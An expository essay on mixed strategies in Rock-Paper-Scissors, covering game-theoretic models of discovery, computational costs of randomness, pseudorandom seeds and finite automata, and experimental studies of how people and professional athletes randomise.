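Osborne and Rubinstein think that people who randomise on purpose usually do it to influence somebody else. A tax authority that audits at random wants taxpayers to know its policy, and it isn't indifferent between policies. Premise 1 excludes this kind of influence, because it holds Bob's mix fixed while Alice considers changing hers. Whether the premise is reasonable depends on what Bob can learn about her.

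Suppose Alice and Bob are strangers who play one round and never meet again. Bob cannot react to a plan he knows nothing about, so Alice can throw rock on a whim. Her choice fits the interpretations based on populations, beliefs and private preferences, none of which requires her to randomise. The safety argument does call for randomising, in case Bob has a good idea of what strangers tend to throw. By randomising, Alice gives up whatever she could have won with a good guess of her own. If she has no guess, she gives up nothing, so a cautious player has some reason to randomise.

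Now suppose that Bob might find out her plan. Reny and Robson (2004), in *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria*, built a model in which each player privately assigns some probability to the opponent's discovering his or her mix. In a simplified version for Rock-Paper-Scissors, Bob discovers Alice's mix with probability *t*, though not the move she draws from it. He then plays his best response, and otherwise he plays the uniform mix. Her average payoff per round is

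−*t* × (the exploitability of her mix).

She loses *t* on average if she throws rock every time, *t*/4 if she plays a 50/25/25 mix, and nothing if she plays the uniform mix. Even if *t* is only one in a thousand, she is no longer indifferent, because the uniform mix is strictly better than every other strategy.

Reny and Robson show that in most two-player games, almost every player in such a model has a strict reason for their choice. They interpret an equilibrium mix as partly deliberate randomising and partly the opponent's uncertainty about which randomisation the player will use. They also prove that some of the randomising is deliberate whenever the equilibrium moves include a cycle of best replies, as rock, paper and scissors do. This seems the best answer to the original puzzle because it keeps premise 3 and drops only the assumption that Alice's plan is perfectly secret.

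In the extreme case, Bob has an exact copy of Alice, which is possible if she is a computer program. He runs the copy, sees its move and plays the move that beats it. If the program is deterministic, Alice loses every round, however complex its reasoning, because the copy goes through the same steps. Private preferences stored in the program don't help, because Bob has copied them too. If Alice instead chooses her moves by rolling a die that Bob can't see, her average payoff rises from −1 to 0.

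Philosophers know a similar problem as Death in Damascus. A traveller must choose between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death waits in whichever city a perfect predictor says the traveller will choose. Zollman explains that if the predictor can foresee that the traveller will toss a coin but not how it will land, tossing it raises the chance of survival from zero to one half. If the predictor can also read the traveller's mind after the toss, the coin does not improve that chance.

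The same condition applies to Alice. She needs a draw that Bob's copy can't reproduce, which rules out a seed stored in the program, and she has to keep the result hidden until both players have moved. Even then, only equal probabilities make her safe. Say she throws 50% rock and 25% each of paper and scissors, and the copy makes its own separate draws. If Bob runs the copy once a round and plays the move that would beat its throw, he gains 1/16 of a point a round on average. If he runs it thousands of times first, he can work out her mix and gain 1/4 of a point a round on average by always throwing paper.

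Human opponents can come close to this by learning faster than the player adapts. The poker professional Annie Duke had this problem against Erik Seidel, who knew her game well. Zollman writes that Seidel adjusted faster whenever she changed her play, so she chose a strategy that limited her worst loss, and beat him. Other poker authors advise players to base their decisions on details that opponents don't know they are using. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, Alice could take her moves from the digits of an old phone number. That might defeat an opponent who only watches her, but a copy of her would know the number too.

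### Drifting away from one third

Opponents who learn slowly fall between the stranger and the copy, and against them a bounded agent can go wrong for a long time without any sign of it. Suppose Alice drifts from equal thirds to 40% rock, 30% paper and 30% scissors while Bob plays the uniform mix. Her average result stays the same. She starts to lose on average only when Bob notices the extra rock, which may take him hundreds of rounds, and switches to paper.

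Even if both players drift away from equal probabilities, the losses can be tiny. Suppose Bob happens to shift to 30% rock, 40% paper and 30% scissors, which is the right direction for exploiting Alice. He gains only 0.01 points a round on average, and Alice would have to play more than 25,000 rounds before a loss at that rate stood out clearly from bad luck.

An agent that judges its strategy only by its payoffs therefore has no reason to keep playing each move one third of the time, and many learning algorithms do drift away from that mix. To stay there, the agent has to follow the mix as a rule, to guard against what an opponent might do later, even though the rule earns nothing extra now. If effort lowers a player's payoff, and rolling a die takes slightly more effort than throwing rock, then rock is the better reply to a uniform opponent. *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass,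 2014) shows that the game may then have no equilibrium.

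## What randomness costs a player with limited computation

Halpern and Pass reach this result with machine games, in which each player chooses a program that picks the move. A player's payoff depends on the moves and on the complexity of the programs, which can measure running time, memory, program length or the use of random bits.

In one example, a player is given a large odd number and can either say whether it is prime or decline to answer. A correct answer wins $2, a wrong answer loses $1,000, and declining pays $1. Standard game theory treats computation as free, so it recommends giving the correct answer however long the number is. But for a long enough number, working out the answer costs more than the extra dollar it earns, so the player should decline.

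### Programs that pay to randomise

In one version of Rock-Paper-Scissors, each player's payoff is the usual score minus 1 point for using a deterministic program or 2 points for using one that randomises. With these deductions, the game provably has no equilibrium.

1. *Neither player randomises.* Suppose Alice's program does. A mix earns the average of what its moves earn, so at least one single move scores as well or better against Bob's program. A program that always throws that move costs 1 point less, so Alice should switch. The same goes for Bob.
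2. *No deterministic pair is stable.* Both programs now throw one move with certainty, and all such programs cost the same. The costs therefore make no difference, and in each of the nine cells of the payoff table at least one player gains by switching.

The proof works as long as randomising carries a larger penalty than throwing rock, even by a millionth of a point, because the uniform mix earns nothing extra to offset the difference. When the difference is that small, Alice has to choose her single move carefully. Halpern and Pass have her throw whatever beats Bob's most likely move, which is good enough with the penalties they use but is not always her best response.

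The game still has an approximate equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain more than a stated small amount by changing. Suppose randomising lowers a player's score by 0.01 points and running a deterministic program does not. If both players use the uniform mix, each averages −0.01. Either could get 0 by always throwing rock, but neither can gain more than 0.01 by any change.

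No other pair of programs improves on this. If both players randomise, their net payoffs sum to −0.02, so at least one of them gets −0.01 or less but could get at least 0 by playing the best single move. If either program is deterministic, one of the players can gain at least half a point by switching. Halpern and Pass point out that an approximate equilibrium becomes exact if the penalty for changing programs is slightly larger than the gain from changing.

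### Exact thirds from coin tosses

An equilibrium can also fail to exist when randomness is not directly penalised. In one variant of the game, the first 10,000 steps of computation carry no penalty and later steps reduce the player's payoff. The programs get their randomness by tossing a fair coin, which cannot produce probabilities of exactly one third in a limited number of tosses.

A program that makes at most *T* coin tosses has 2^*T* equally likely sequences of heads and tails. If it throws rock after *m* of them, the probability of rock is *m*/2^*T*. For this to equal one third, 3*m* would have to equal 2^*T*, which is impossible because no power of 2 is divisible by 3. With ten tosses, the closest possible probability is 341/1024, or about 0.3330.

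A program that uses a fair coin to play each move with probability exactly 1/3 can't have an upper limit on its tosses. It can toss the coin twice and play rock on two heads, paper on heads then tails, and scissors on tails then heads. If it gets two tails, it starts again. The three moves are equally likely whenever it stops. Each pair of tosses produces a move with probability 3/4, so the program needs 4/3 pairs on average, or 8/3 tosses. The chance that it is still going after 20 tosses is (1/4)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576.

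This program always has some chance of running past its free steps, so no equilibrium exists. Playing the best single move is free and scores at least as well, so no player would use a program that might incur a charge. Both players must then use programs that always finish in time. Such programs can't play exact thirds, so each player could average more than 0 with a best response to the other's bias. Their payoffs sum to 0, so at least one of them averages 0 or less and would gain by switching to that response.

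If the program gives up after 20 tosses and throws rock, rock is more likely than each of the other moves by 1/1,048,576. A best-responding opponent wins, on average, less than a millionth of a point a round. Halpern and Pass suggest giving up after 10,000 tosses, which reduces the loss to 2^−10,000, a decimal with about 3,000 zeros after the point. If both players do this, they are in an approximate equilibrium whose difference from an exact one is too small to matter in practice.

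The difficulty comes from using coin tosses to produce probabilities of exactly one third. A six-sided die gives exact thirds in a single roll. Coins are enough in the game where a win with rock scores 2, because the equilibrium mix is 1/4 rock, 1/2 paper and 1/4 scissors, which takes exactly two tosses. That game has an exact equilibrium even when only the first 10,000 steps are free.

Orzech and Rinard (2023) explain in *Randomness Requirements and Asymmetries in Nash Equilibria* that the number of random bits needed to sample a mix exactly is its entropy, up to a constant. The entropy of equal thirds is 1.585 bits, about one less than the 8/3 tosses above. Alice can remove most of this difference by drawing several moves at once. Eight tosses have 256 possible results, and five moves have 243 possible sequences. If she assigns one result to each sequence and tosses all eight again when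 she gets one of the 13 left over, she averages 1.69 tosses a move.

Orzech and Rinard separately measure how much storage a mix needs, using the common denominator of its probabilities. The 40/30/30 mix has less entropy than equal thirds but a larger denominator, 10 instead of 3. Storage is no obstacle in Rock-Paper-Scissors, but in some larger games the denominator for one player's only equilibrium mix grows exponentially with the number of moves, while the opponent's grows only in proportion to that number. In one of their examples, with eight moves each, one player needs a denominator of 34 and the other needs 8.

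### Is it realistic to charge for randomness?

Halpern and Pass prove that an equilibrium always exists in games with computable payoffs and finitely many deterministic programs, if randomising carries no penalty. Players may randomise among the programs, and their payoff is reduced only for the computation of the program that runs. The proof treats each program as a move in an ordinary game, with the penalty for its computation already subtracted from the payoff. This game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies by Nash's theorem.

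They then show that a program can carry out the mix. It tosses coins to generate the binary digits of a random number between 0 and 1, and stops once the digits determine which move's share of that range contains the number. For equal thirds this takes three tosses on average. The number of tosses has no upper limit either, but here the extra tosses carry no penalty.

Ben-Sasson, Kalai and Kalai, in *An Approach to Bounded Rationality*, also assign a cost to each pure strategy but none to mixing. They prove that two-player zero-sum games still have equilibria under these costs. In the proof, the cost of a player's strategy is added to the opponent's payoff. This doesn't change what a player gains by switching strategy, and it makes the game zero-sum again, so von Neumann's theorem applies.

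Suppose each player loses 0.1 points whenever they throw rock. In the new equilibrium, both still throw rock a third of the time, but they throw paper 30% of the time and scissors about 37%. Against this mix, rock scores about 0.067 points on average, which leaves −0.033 after the deduction. Paper and scissors also average −0.033.

Whether randomising takes effort depends on the player. Most computers can produce random numbers with almost no computation, and Halpern and Pass accept that using a randomising device may take essentially no effort in some settings. They add that if a mixed strategy only describes the opponent's beliefs, nobody randomises and there is nothing to penalise. A penalty for randomising is more plausible for people, who find it hard to act randomly. A tennis player who uses some detail of the surroundings to decide where to serve might lose concentration.

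Halpern and Pass suggest that such costs may explain why championship Rock-Paper-Scissors players do not randomise uniformly. The explanation is plausible but hard to test, because the model can account for almost any behaviour if the costs are chosen to fit. Halpern and Pass acknowledge this objection and propose experiments to measure the costs.

The result that no equilibrium exists also depends on the players' mixes staying completely secret. If Bob has a 2% chance of discovering Alice's mix, as in the simplified version of Reny and Robson's model, always throwing rock loses her 0.02 points a round on average. The uniform mix is then her best choice again, even if randomising takes 0.01 points off her score. A small deduction for randomising therefore matters only when the risk of discovery is even smaller.

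### Random bits for a whole match

The number of random bits a player needs grows in proportion to the length of the match. Hubáček and colleagues prove this for games in which every single-round equilibrium gives each player only the minmax payoff, the lowest payoff that opponents can force on that player. If a player's strategy has an entropy of at least *β* bits in every single-round equilibrium, that player's strategy for an *n*-round match has an entropy of at least *nβ* bits in every equilibrium. The theorem assumes a fixed number of rounds and players with unlimited computing power.

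Every two-player zero-sum game meets the condition on payoffs. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, *β* is about 1.585 bits. The players cannot save random bits by agreeing to be predictable for a while, because Bob can exploit any round in which Alice does not play each move with probability one third, and she has no way to punish him.

In some other games, players need almost no randomness because they can threaten punishment instead. Hubáček and colleagues add two moves, Cooperate and Punish, to matching pennies. Two cooperating players earn 3 each per round. A player who shows heads or tails against a cooperator earns 6 once, but the opponent then punishes for the rest of the match, which limits the cheat to at most −3 a round. Cheating therefore doesn't raise a player's total, so both players can cooperate until the last round and toss only one coin each, however long the match is.

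Budinich and Fortnow found that an *n*-round match of ordinary matching pennies has an approximate equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than *γ* points a round by changing strategy, if and only if both players have (1 − *γ*)*n* random bits. With 90 bits each for 100 rounds, the players can randomise for 90 rounds and then follow fixed lists of moves on which each wins five of the last ten. A player who exploited the other's list would win all ten, for an average gain of at most 0.1 points a round over the match.

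If a match never ends but later rounds count for less, a finite supply of random bits is enough for an approximate equilibrium. When each round counts 5% less than the one before, 104 bits per player keep the total gain from exploiting the opponent below 0.1 points.

A player short of random bits loses slightly less in Rock-Paper-Scissors. Abraham Neyman and Daijiro Okada (2000) worked out what a player with limited entropy can guarantee in a long zero-sum match, and Hubáček and colleagues give their formula. By this formula, a player who is slightly short should use the uniform mix in most rounds and drop one move completely in the others, for instance by playing rock 1/3 of the time and paper 2/3. Each of these other rounds saves 2/3 of a bit and loses 1/3 of a point.

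A player with 90% of the random bits needed for equilibrium play loses about 0.08 points a round to an opponent who knows the player's method and has unlimited computing power. Making every round slightly uneven would be a much worse way to save bits, because a 40/30/30 mix loses more points per round and saves less than 1% of the bits.

### Players with limited memory

Other theorists have limited a player's memory by modelling the player as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. Each state specifies a move, and the opponent's move determines which state comes next. An automaton needs three states to cycle through rock, paper and scissors. Research on games between automata began with Neyman's work in 1985, and much of it concerns cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Elchanan Ben-Porath (1993), however, proved two theorems about zero-sum games.

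*Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (Makarov, 2020) restates earlier results on games between finite automata. Suppose Alice can choose any automaton with *n* states and Bob can choose any with a larger number, *f*(*n*), and each may choose at random. If *f*(*n*) grows more slowly than exponentially, Bob's advantage disappears as *n* increases, and the average payoff approaches the value of a single round, which is 0 in Rock-Paper-Scissors.

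A simple case suggests why Bob needs exponentially many states. Alice picks a random loop of *n* moves and repeats it for the whole match, which takes *n* states. Bob can predict her moves from the second pass onwards if his automaton has stored the loop. But there are 3^*n* possible loops, and the automaton needs a separate state for each one it might have to store.

Ben-Porath's other theorem shows that a large enough automaton can exploit every small one. The large automaton assumes it faces a particular opponent and plays the best responses to it. After a loss, it assumes the next possible opponent instead, and it continues until its responses keep winning. Beating every ten-state automaton this way in matching pennies, also called odds and evens, takes up to about 10²⁵ states.

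Makarov cut the number of states to roughly 2^*n* times a polynomial in *n*, and proved that about 2^*n* are necessary. The reduction comes from guessing only how the opponent moves while it is losing, since its behaviour after a win doesn't matter once it stops winning.

These large numbers make Alice look safer than she is. A memory of *n* bits has 2^*n* possible states, so an ordinary program needs only about 160 bits to store a loop of 100 Rock-Paper-Scissors moves. If Bob uses a computer and knows the loop's length, Alice is safe for the first 100 rounds but loses every round after that.

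### Short secret seeds

Alice is much safer when her opponent, Bob, has limited computing time. She can stretch a short random seed with a pseudorandom generator and convert the output into moves. If Bob cannot distinguish the output from true randomness, he cannot exploit it.

The proof uses Bob's program to test the generator that produces Alice's moves. Suppose the program averaged noticeably more than 0 against those moves. It would average 0 against truly random moves, so anybody could run it against an unknown sequence and use the score to tell whether the sequence came from the generator. This contradicts the assumption that no feasible program can distinguish the generator's output from truly random moves.

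Budinich and Fortnow use this argument to show that players with realistic computing power need far fewer random bits than rounds. In a long enough match of *n* rounds of matching pennies, √*n* bits, or any smaller fixed power of *n*, are enough for an approximate equilibrium. If Bob's computing time has a fixed limit and Alice has more, she may need only a few extra bits each time the match doubles in length.

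Budinich and Fortnow show that short seeds give an approximate equilibrium for players with realistic computing power if and only if one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is a likely example, because finding the primes from their product seems to be very hard, but nobody has proved that any one-way functions exist.

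If one-way functions do not exist, an efficient program can exploit any opponent whose supply of random bits grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Hubáček and colleagues prove this for every two-player zero-sum game in which no single move is always at least as good as the others, a condition that Rock-Paper-Scissors meets. The program learns enough about the opponent's seed to predict a move and profit from it. Their proof guarantees a fixed gain in only one round, and they leave open whether an efficient program could win a fixed amount per round.

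If Bob knows Alice's generator but not her seed, he can search for the seed by trying every possible value, and the time this takes depends heavily on the seed's length. If the seed has 128 bits, Alice's moves contain enough information to identify it after about 81 rounds, but a computer testing a billion billion seeds a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. A 32-bit seed has only about 4.3 billion possible values. Bob needs little more than 20 rounds to identify it, and a modern computer can try every value quickly.

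An opponent who would rather save the computation that prediction takes is even easier to deter. Halpern and Pass describe a simplified tennis match in which the server uses a generator with a short seed and the receiver can use computation to predict the next serve. If the generator is good enough, the expected gain from predicting is too small to justify the computation, so in equilibrium the receiver does not try.

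A pseudorandom generator gives no protection once the opponent learns the seed or reconstructs the generator's internal state. A language model that builds its own seed from its prompt has this problem if its opponent can read the prompt. In a tournament for Rock-Paper-Scissors programs, Tim Dierks's program Nostradamus reverse-engineered random(), the function that supplied the random numbers, and scored 100% against the player listed as "Random (Optimal)" (Billings, 1999). Nostradamus was entered in an unofficial class that allowed such tricks.

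## How people depart from equal and independent choices

A person playing without dice or a computer has to make up each move. Since the 1950s, psychologists have tested how well people do this by asking them to write down or call out a series as random as coin tosses. Much as in Rock-Paper-Scissors, people come fairly close to the right frequencies, but the order of their choices is noticeably not random.

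### Made-up random sequences

*Generation of Random Sequences by Human Subjects* (Wagenaar, 1972) reviews 15 experiments in which adults tried to produce random series without feedback. Almost all the experimenters found systematic departures from randomness, and most found that people switch between options too often, so their series contain too few long runs. In a series of fair coin tosses, one run in 16 lasts five tosses or more. If a person switches 60% of the time instead of 50%, only about one run in 39 lasts that long.

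Only one experimenter, Ross (1955), thought his subjects were good randomisers. They stamped an X or an O on cards, and Wagenaar suspects that bored subjects kept using the stamp already in their hand, which would have cancelled out the usual excess of switching.

Wagenaar was cautious about everything beyond the basic finding. The experiments used between 2 and 26 options, series of 20 to 2,520 responses and groups of 2 to 124 people, and no two differed in just one respect. Speeding people up made their series less random in some experiments and more random in another. Few experimenters looked for patterns longer than three responses. But three of the studies found that people become less random as the number of options grows, which suggests that they would randomise less well in Rock-Paper-Scissors than when imitating coin tosses.

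People may switch too often because they don't remember enough of their earlier choices, because they try to balance the options within short stretches, as Alice does when she plays three shuffled cards in turn, or because they have a mistaken idea of what randomness looks like. To test the last explanation, experimenters asked people to pick out the truly random series from a set. Baddeley reported that his subjects could do it, but Mittenecker, Zwaan and Wagenaar found that theirs could not and preferred series with too much switching. Falk and Konold (1997) consider such judgements better evidence of how people understand randomness than the series people produce, and they too found that people rate series with too many switches as the most random. If people do have this mistaken idea, a player who checks her recent moves and corrects whatever looks unrandom may be adding the bias herself.

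Nobody in these 15 experiments lost anything by being predictable. Amnon Rapoport and David Budescu (1992) compared people who played matching pennies against each other with people who were told to produce a random series. The players' choices were closer to random, though still not fully random. Yuan and Tessler, in *Generating Random Sequences For You*, later tried to explain this difference by modelling what players assume about their opponents' intentions. Facing an opponent who punishes patterns may help people choose more randomly, and so may having something to think about other than looking random.

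However, the improvement is not reliable. In *Subjective randomization in one- and two-person games*, Budescu and Rapoport (1994) reported two further experiments, one with three options, and found similar departures from randomness in both types of game.

### Choices near one third that still cycle

*Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Wang, Xu and Zhou, 2014) reports a detailed laboratory study of order in the game, run at Zhejiang University in China. The researchers divided 360 students into 60 groups of six, and each group played 300 rounds. In every round a computer paired the six players at random, and they had up to 40 seconds to choose a move. Each player then saw their own payoff and the opponent's move. Players earned real money, about 50 yuan each if everyone played the equilibrium.

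A tie paid 1 point, a loss 0 and a win *a* points, where *a* was fixed for each session at 1.1, 2, 4, 9 or 100. Twelve groups played each version. With *a* = 2, the game is the standard one with a point added to every payoff. The other versions are not zero-sum, but playing each move a third of the time is an equilibrium in all of them.

The size of *a* should affect how stable that equilibrium is. Zhou (2016) explains in *The Rock-Paper-Scissors Game* that when *a* is below 2, a small group with a shared bias does better than everyone else, like the rock-throwing mutants in the version that pays extra for ties. When *a* is above 2, the group does worse, so a population should return to equal thirds after a small disturbance.

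On average, the students threw rock 36% of the time, paper 33% and scissors 32%. Wang and colleagues call this consistent with the equilibrium, but that description fits the group average better than it fits individual students. Someone who played the uniform mix for 300 rounds would usually end up within about 3 percentage points of one third. The students' rates had standard deviations of 6 to 8 points, and individual rates for rock ranged from 11% to 68%. Some students strongly favoured one move, but these preferences largely cancelled out in the average.

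Wang and colleagues counted how many of the six players chose each move in a round and plotted the result as a point in a triangle, with equal numbers at the centre. They then measured how far the point travelled around the centre from one round to the next. If all six players drew independently from fixed mixes, clockwise and anticlockwise movements would cancel out over time. But in 48 of the 59 groups they analysed, the net movement was from a surplus of rock to a surplus of paper, then scissors, then rock again. (They left out one group whose players hardly ever changed their moves.) The cycling was slow, with one net cycle every 32 to 56 rounds on average, and slightly faster in the second half of the session. The cycling did not depend significantly on *a*.

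Wang and colleagues explain the cycles with a model in which each player reacts only to their own last result:

1. After each round, the player notes whether it was a win, a tie or a loss.
2. The player then repeats the last move, upgrades to the move that beats it (rock to paper) or downgrades to the move that it beats (rock to scissors).
3. The probabilities of these three options depend on the result, but not on whether the last move was rock, paper or scissors.

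After a win, the students repeated their move more often than they changed it in either direction. After a loss, they were most likely to downgrade in the versions where *a* was at least 2.

An exaggerated example shows how this turns a surplus of rock into a surplus of paper. Suppose winners always repeat and losers always downgrade. Four of the six players throw rock, one throws paper and one throws scissors, and the computer pairs rock with paper, rock with scissors and rock with rock. In the first pair, the paper player wins and repeats, while the rock player switches to scissors. In the second, the rock player wins and repeats, while the scissors player switches to paper. These four players now throw two papers, one rock and one scissors. If the tied pair choose at random, paper will on average be the most common move in the next round. The same steps then lead from paper to scissors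 and from scissors to rock.

The table compares the model with a simpler one in which players react only to their own last move and ignore the result. It gives the average number of net cycles in 300 rounds.

| Payoff for a win | Observed | Players react to their last result | Players react only to their last move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9.3 | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 7.8 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 9.3 | 9.0 | −0.7 |
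| 9 | 6.6 | 5.4 | −2.2 |
| 100 | 5.4 | 5.1 | −2.4 |

The model fits well, but Wang and colleagues took its probabilities from the same groups whose cycles it had to reproduce. The fit is therefore strong evidence that these reactions are enough to cause the cycles, but not that they would predict a new group's play. Whether cycles appear may also depend on the set-up. Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2014), in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, found persistent cycles when players could change their moves at any moment, but Wang and colleagues note that the same experiment found little or no evidence of cycles when play was divided into separate rounds.

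These reactions don't show up in move counts, because the model treats rock, paper and scissors alike and each player therefore throws every move a third of the time in the long run. An opponent who noticed the reactions could still exploit them, but the students had little opportunity because they had only a one in five chance of meeting the same person in the next round.

In some versions of the game, players could earn more by reacting to results. When a win is worth more than 2 points, a group earns more if it ties less often. Wang and colleagues searched 2.4 billion sets of probabilities and found some that would earn about 10% more than equal thirds when *a* is large. With one of these sets, players almost always repeat their last move, so an outsider who noticed would beat them nearly every time. The extra earnings last only while everybody in the group behaves this way, and there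 are none in the standard game, where the payoffs in each round have a fixed sum.

### Reactions to losing

Dyson, Wilbiks and colleagues (2016), in *Negative outcomes evoke cyclic irrational decisions in Rock, Paper, Scissors*, examined the same reactions in individuals. They had 31 people play 225 rounds against a computer that chose each move with probability one third, without telling them how it played. The participants threw rock 35.6% of the time, paper 32.2% and scissors 32.2%, which is not a statistically significant departure from one third.

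Their next move depended on the result of the previous round. After a loss or a tie, they changed their move more often than they should have, leaning slightly towards downgrading after a loss and mostly upgrading after a tie. After a win, they tended to repeat their move, but the tendency was not significant. People who had just upgraded were also more likely to upgrade again, and those who had just downgraded were more likely to downgrade again.

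A player who always threw whatever would have beaten the opponent's last move would show all of these reactions. If Alice loses with rock, Bob threw paper, and the move that beats paper is scissors, a downgrade. If she ties with rock, the move that beats Bob's rock is paper, an upgrade. If she wins with rock, Bob threw scissors, and she should throw rock again. Dyson and colleagues noticed part of this pattern when they found that participants were more likely to throw rock after the computer had thrown scissors, whatever the result. The rule would make sense against an opponent who tends to repeat moves, but this computer did not.

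The effects were small. Dyson and colleagues point out that no money was at stake and that the computer never exploited players' habits.

Reactions to losing seem harder to change than reactions to winning. Forder and Dyson (2016), in *Behavioural and neural modulation of win-stay but not lose-shift strategies*, varied the value of wins and losses. This made players repeat winning moves more often but hardly changed how often they switched after losing. Players also decided faster after a loss.

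Arai, Jacob and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits*, had people play against a program that exploited their habits. It predicted each player's next move from the last two moves on both sides and kept learning throughout the game. Over 300 rounds, 298 volunteers finished an average of 15.4 wins behind the program, a loss of about 0.05 points a round. The standard deviation of this margin was 28 wins, about twice what luck alone would produce. These figures exclude people who took less than 0.6 seconds a round, who tended to do worse.

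Averaged over the players and the whole game, most reactions to the last round had probabilities close to one third. Arai and colleagues argue that players do follow rules, such as upgrading after every win, but drop them abruptly after a short time, so the rules don't show up in the averages. In support of this, simulated players who chose at random showed such rules only about as often as chance would suggest. Players also recovered ground when they changed rules, against a program that was still predicting their old behaviour. This is weaker evidence, because a random player's accidental streak would also help a learning program while it lasted and mislead it when it ended.

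People may partly make up for being poor randomisers by changing their habits before an opponent can learn them, though the program they played against still won overall.

People who play each other for a long time show similar habits. Moerel, Grootswagers and colleagues (2025), in *Neural decoding of competitive decision-making in Rock–Paper–Scissors*, had 31 pairs each play 480 games in separate rooms while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. Rock was the favourite move of 52% of the players, paper of 34% and scissors of 15%. Many players changed their move more often than random play would, whatever the previous result. A simple statistical model based on a player's previous games predicted the next move better than chance for most players.

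The random-sequence experiments also found this excess of switching, but the Zhejiang study did not. Its students were more likely to repeat a move than to shift in either direction, especially when a win paid only slightly more than a tie. A player therefore can't safely assume that every opponent switches too much. The payoffs and the frequent changes of partner may explain the difference, but no experiment described here has isolated the cause.

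Moerel and colleagues also trained a program to recognise players' choices from the brain recordings. It could identify a player's move more accurately than chance before the player pressed a button. It could not detect the opponent's upcoming move during the same period, so the players were apparently not predicting each other reliably. It could, however, detect both players' previous moves.

When Moerel and colleagues separated the overall winners from the losers, only the losers' recordings showed clear traces of previous moves. They suggest that dwelling on the last game may have hurt the losers. The evidence for this is thin, because most of the results favoured no difference when they compared the two groups directly. Many matches were also close, and two random players would finish 480 games about 14 wins apart on average, so some of the winners were probably just lucky.

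### A million matches with a scouting sheet

In 2007, a Facebook game called Roshambull showed players their opponents' habits, which players in laboratory games have to find out for themselves. Before each best-of-three match, a player saw how often the opponent had thrown each move, both overall and on the first throw, as well as every throw from the opponent's last five matches. Batzilis, Jaffe and colleagues (2019), in *Behavior in Strategic Settings*, analysed over a million of these matches, concentrating on first throws. Some 340,000 people started at least one match in the game's first three months. Most played only a few, but 7,758 played at least a hundred, which was enough matches to study each of them individually.

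Among these experienced players, 18% threw rock, paper and scissors at frequencies that differed significantly from one third each, and 47% reacted significantly to the opponent's record. Chance alone would produce about 5% in each test. Players threw rock in 47% of matches against opponents who had opened with scissors more than 42% of the time, but in only 28% of matches against those who had done so less than 25% of the time. The reaction grew stronger with experience and when the opponent's record was longer. Batzilis and colleagues also found that players' throws depended on their own earlier ones, both within and between matches.

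The players used the record only roughly. Many seemed to throw whatever beat the opponent's most common move and ignore the rarest one, which also affects the best response. Batzilis and colleagues found that a model of this behaviour fitted half of the players they could compare better than two models of more careful play did.

Players who reacted to their opponent's record also became predictable. If Bob's record is full of rock, Alice is likely to throw paper, so Bob should throw scissors. Batzilis and colleagues estimated that players ignored their opponent's record in about 74% of throws, gave the best response to it in 18.5%, and anticipated the opponent's response to their own record in 7.7%. The table shows what different ways of playing would earn if each throw carried a $1 bet.

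| Way of playing | Wins | Losses | Average gain per throw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform mix | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 |
| Average experienced player | 34.7% | 33.2% | 1.5 cents |
| Always best-respond to the opponent's record | 35.1% | 32.6% | 2.5 cents |
| Best-respond to a statistical prediction of the opponent's throw | 41.7% | 27.4% | 14.3 cents |
| Always anticipate the opponent's response to your record | 42.7% | 27.7% | 14.9 cents |

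In Roshambull, an opponent could gain little by exploiting a player's unequal frequencies, but about six times as much by exploiting the player's attempts to exploit other people's frequencies. Almost nobody made the larger gain. It required players to know their own record, and the game showed them only their opponent's. When other people's reactions made rock advantageous, players were, if anything, slightly less likely to throw it. An experiment by Brockbank and Vul shows that people are also slow to find some patterns even in programmed opponents, so a predictable player can go unexploited for a long time.

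### Professionals

Experience made the Roshambull players better at winning, but also more reactive. Professional athletes have far more practice and much more to lose, and several economists have studied them to test whether anyone plays a mixed equilibrium.

In equilibrium, a tennis server who aims sometimes left and sometimes right should win the same share of points in both directions, and the order of the serves should be unpredictable. Equal winning rates are weak evidence that the server randomises well, because they also depend on how the receiver divides attention between the two sides. A server who alternated left and right would be completely predictable, but could still win equally often on both sides if the receiver ignored the order.

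Mark Walker and John Wooders (2001) tested both predictions in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*. They analysed ten matches between top male players and treated each server's serves from each side of the court as a separate game, which gave 40 cases. Winning rates for serves to the left and right differed significantly in only one case, while chance alone would produce about two. However, the players switched direction too often for their serves to be independent. They randomised better than most laboratory subjects, but had the same bias that Wagenaar described.

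A penalty kick in football is closer to a single round of Rock-Paper-Scissors. The ball arrives so quickly that the goalkeeper must pick a side at about the moment of the kick. Pierre-André Chiappori, Steven Levitt and Timothy Groseclose (2002) studied 459 penalties from the French and Italian leagues. Few players had taken enough penalties to be tested separately, so they worked out which equilibrium predictions still hold when the data combine players with different strengths. They found no significant difference between kickers' scoring rates to the left, right and centre.

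Ignacio Palacios-Huerta (2003) collected data on 1,417 penalty kicks, including at least 30 for each of 22 kickers and 20 goalkeepers. Kickers scored well over 90% of the time when the goalkeeper chose the wrong side. They scored 70% of the time when both players chose the kicker's stronger side and 58% when both chose the weaker side. These rates imply that kickers should aim for the stronger side 61% of the time and goalkeepers should go there 58% of the time. The actual figures were 60% and 58%. Palacios-Huerta also found that individual players' choices were mostly independent of their earlier ones.

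Penalty kicks are the best evidence that people can meet both requirements, but they make independence unusually easy. A kicker may wait weeks between penalties and then face a different goalkeeper, whereas a tennis player may serve dozens of times in an hour to the same opponent. Thirty or forty kicks are also too few to detect a mild tendency to switch.

Kenneth Kovash and Levitt (2009) found the same tendency in far more data, covering more than three million baseball pitches and 125,000 plays in American football. In both sports, teams switched between types of play too often. Winning rates also differed between types of play, with pitchers throwing too many fastballs and football teams passing too little.

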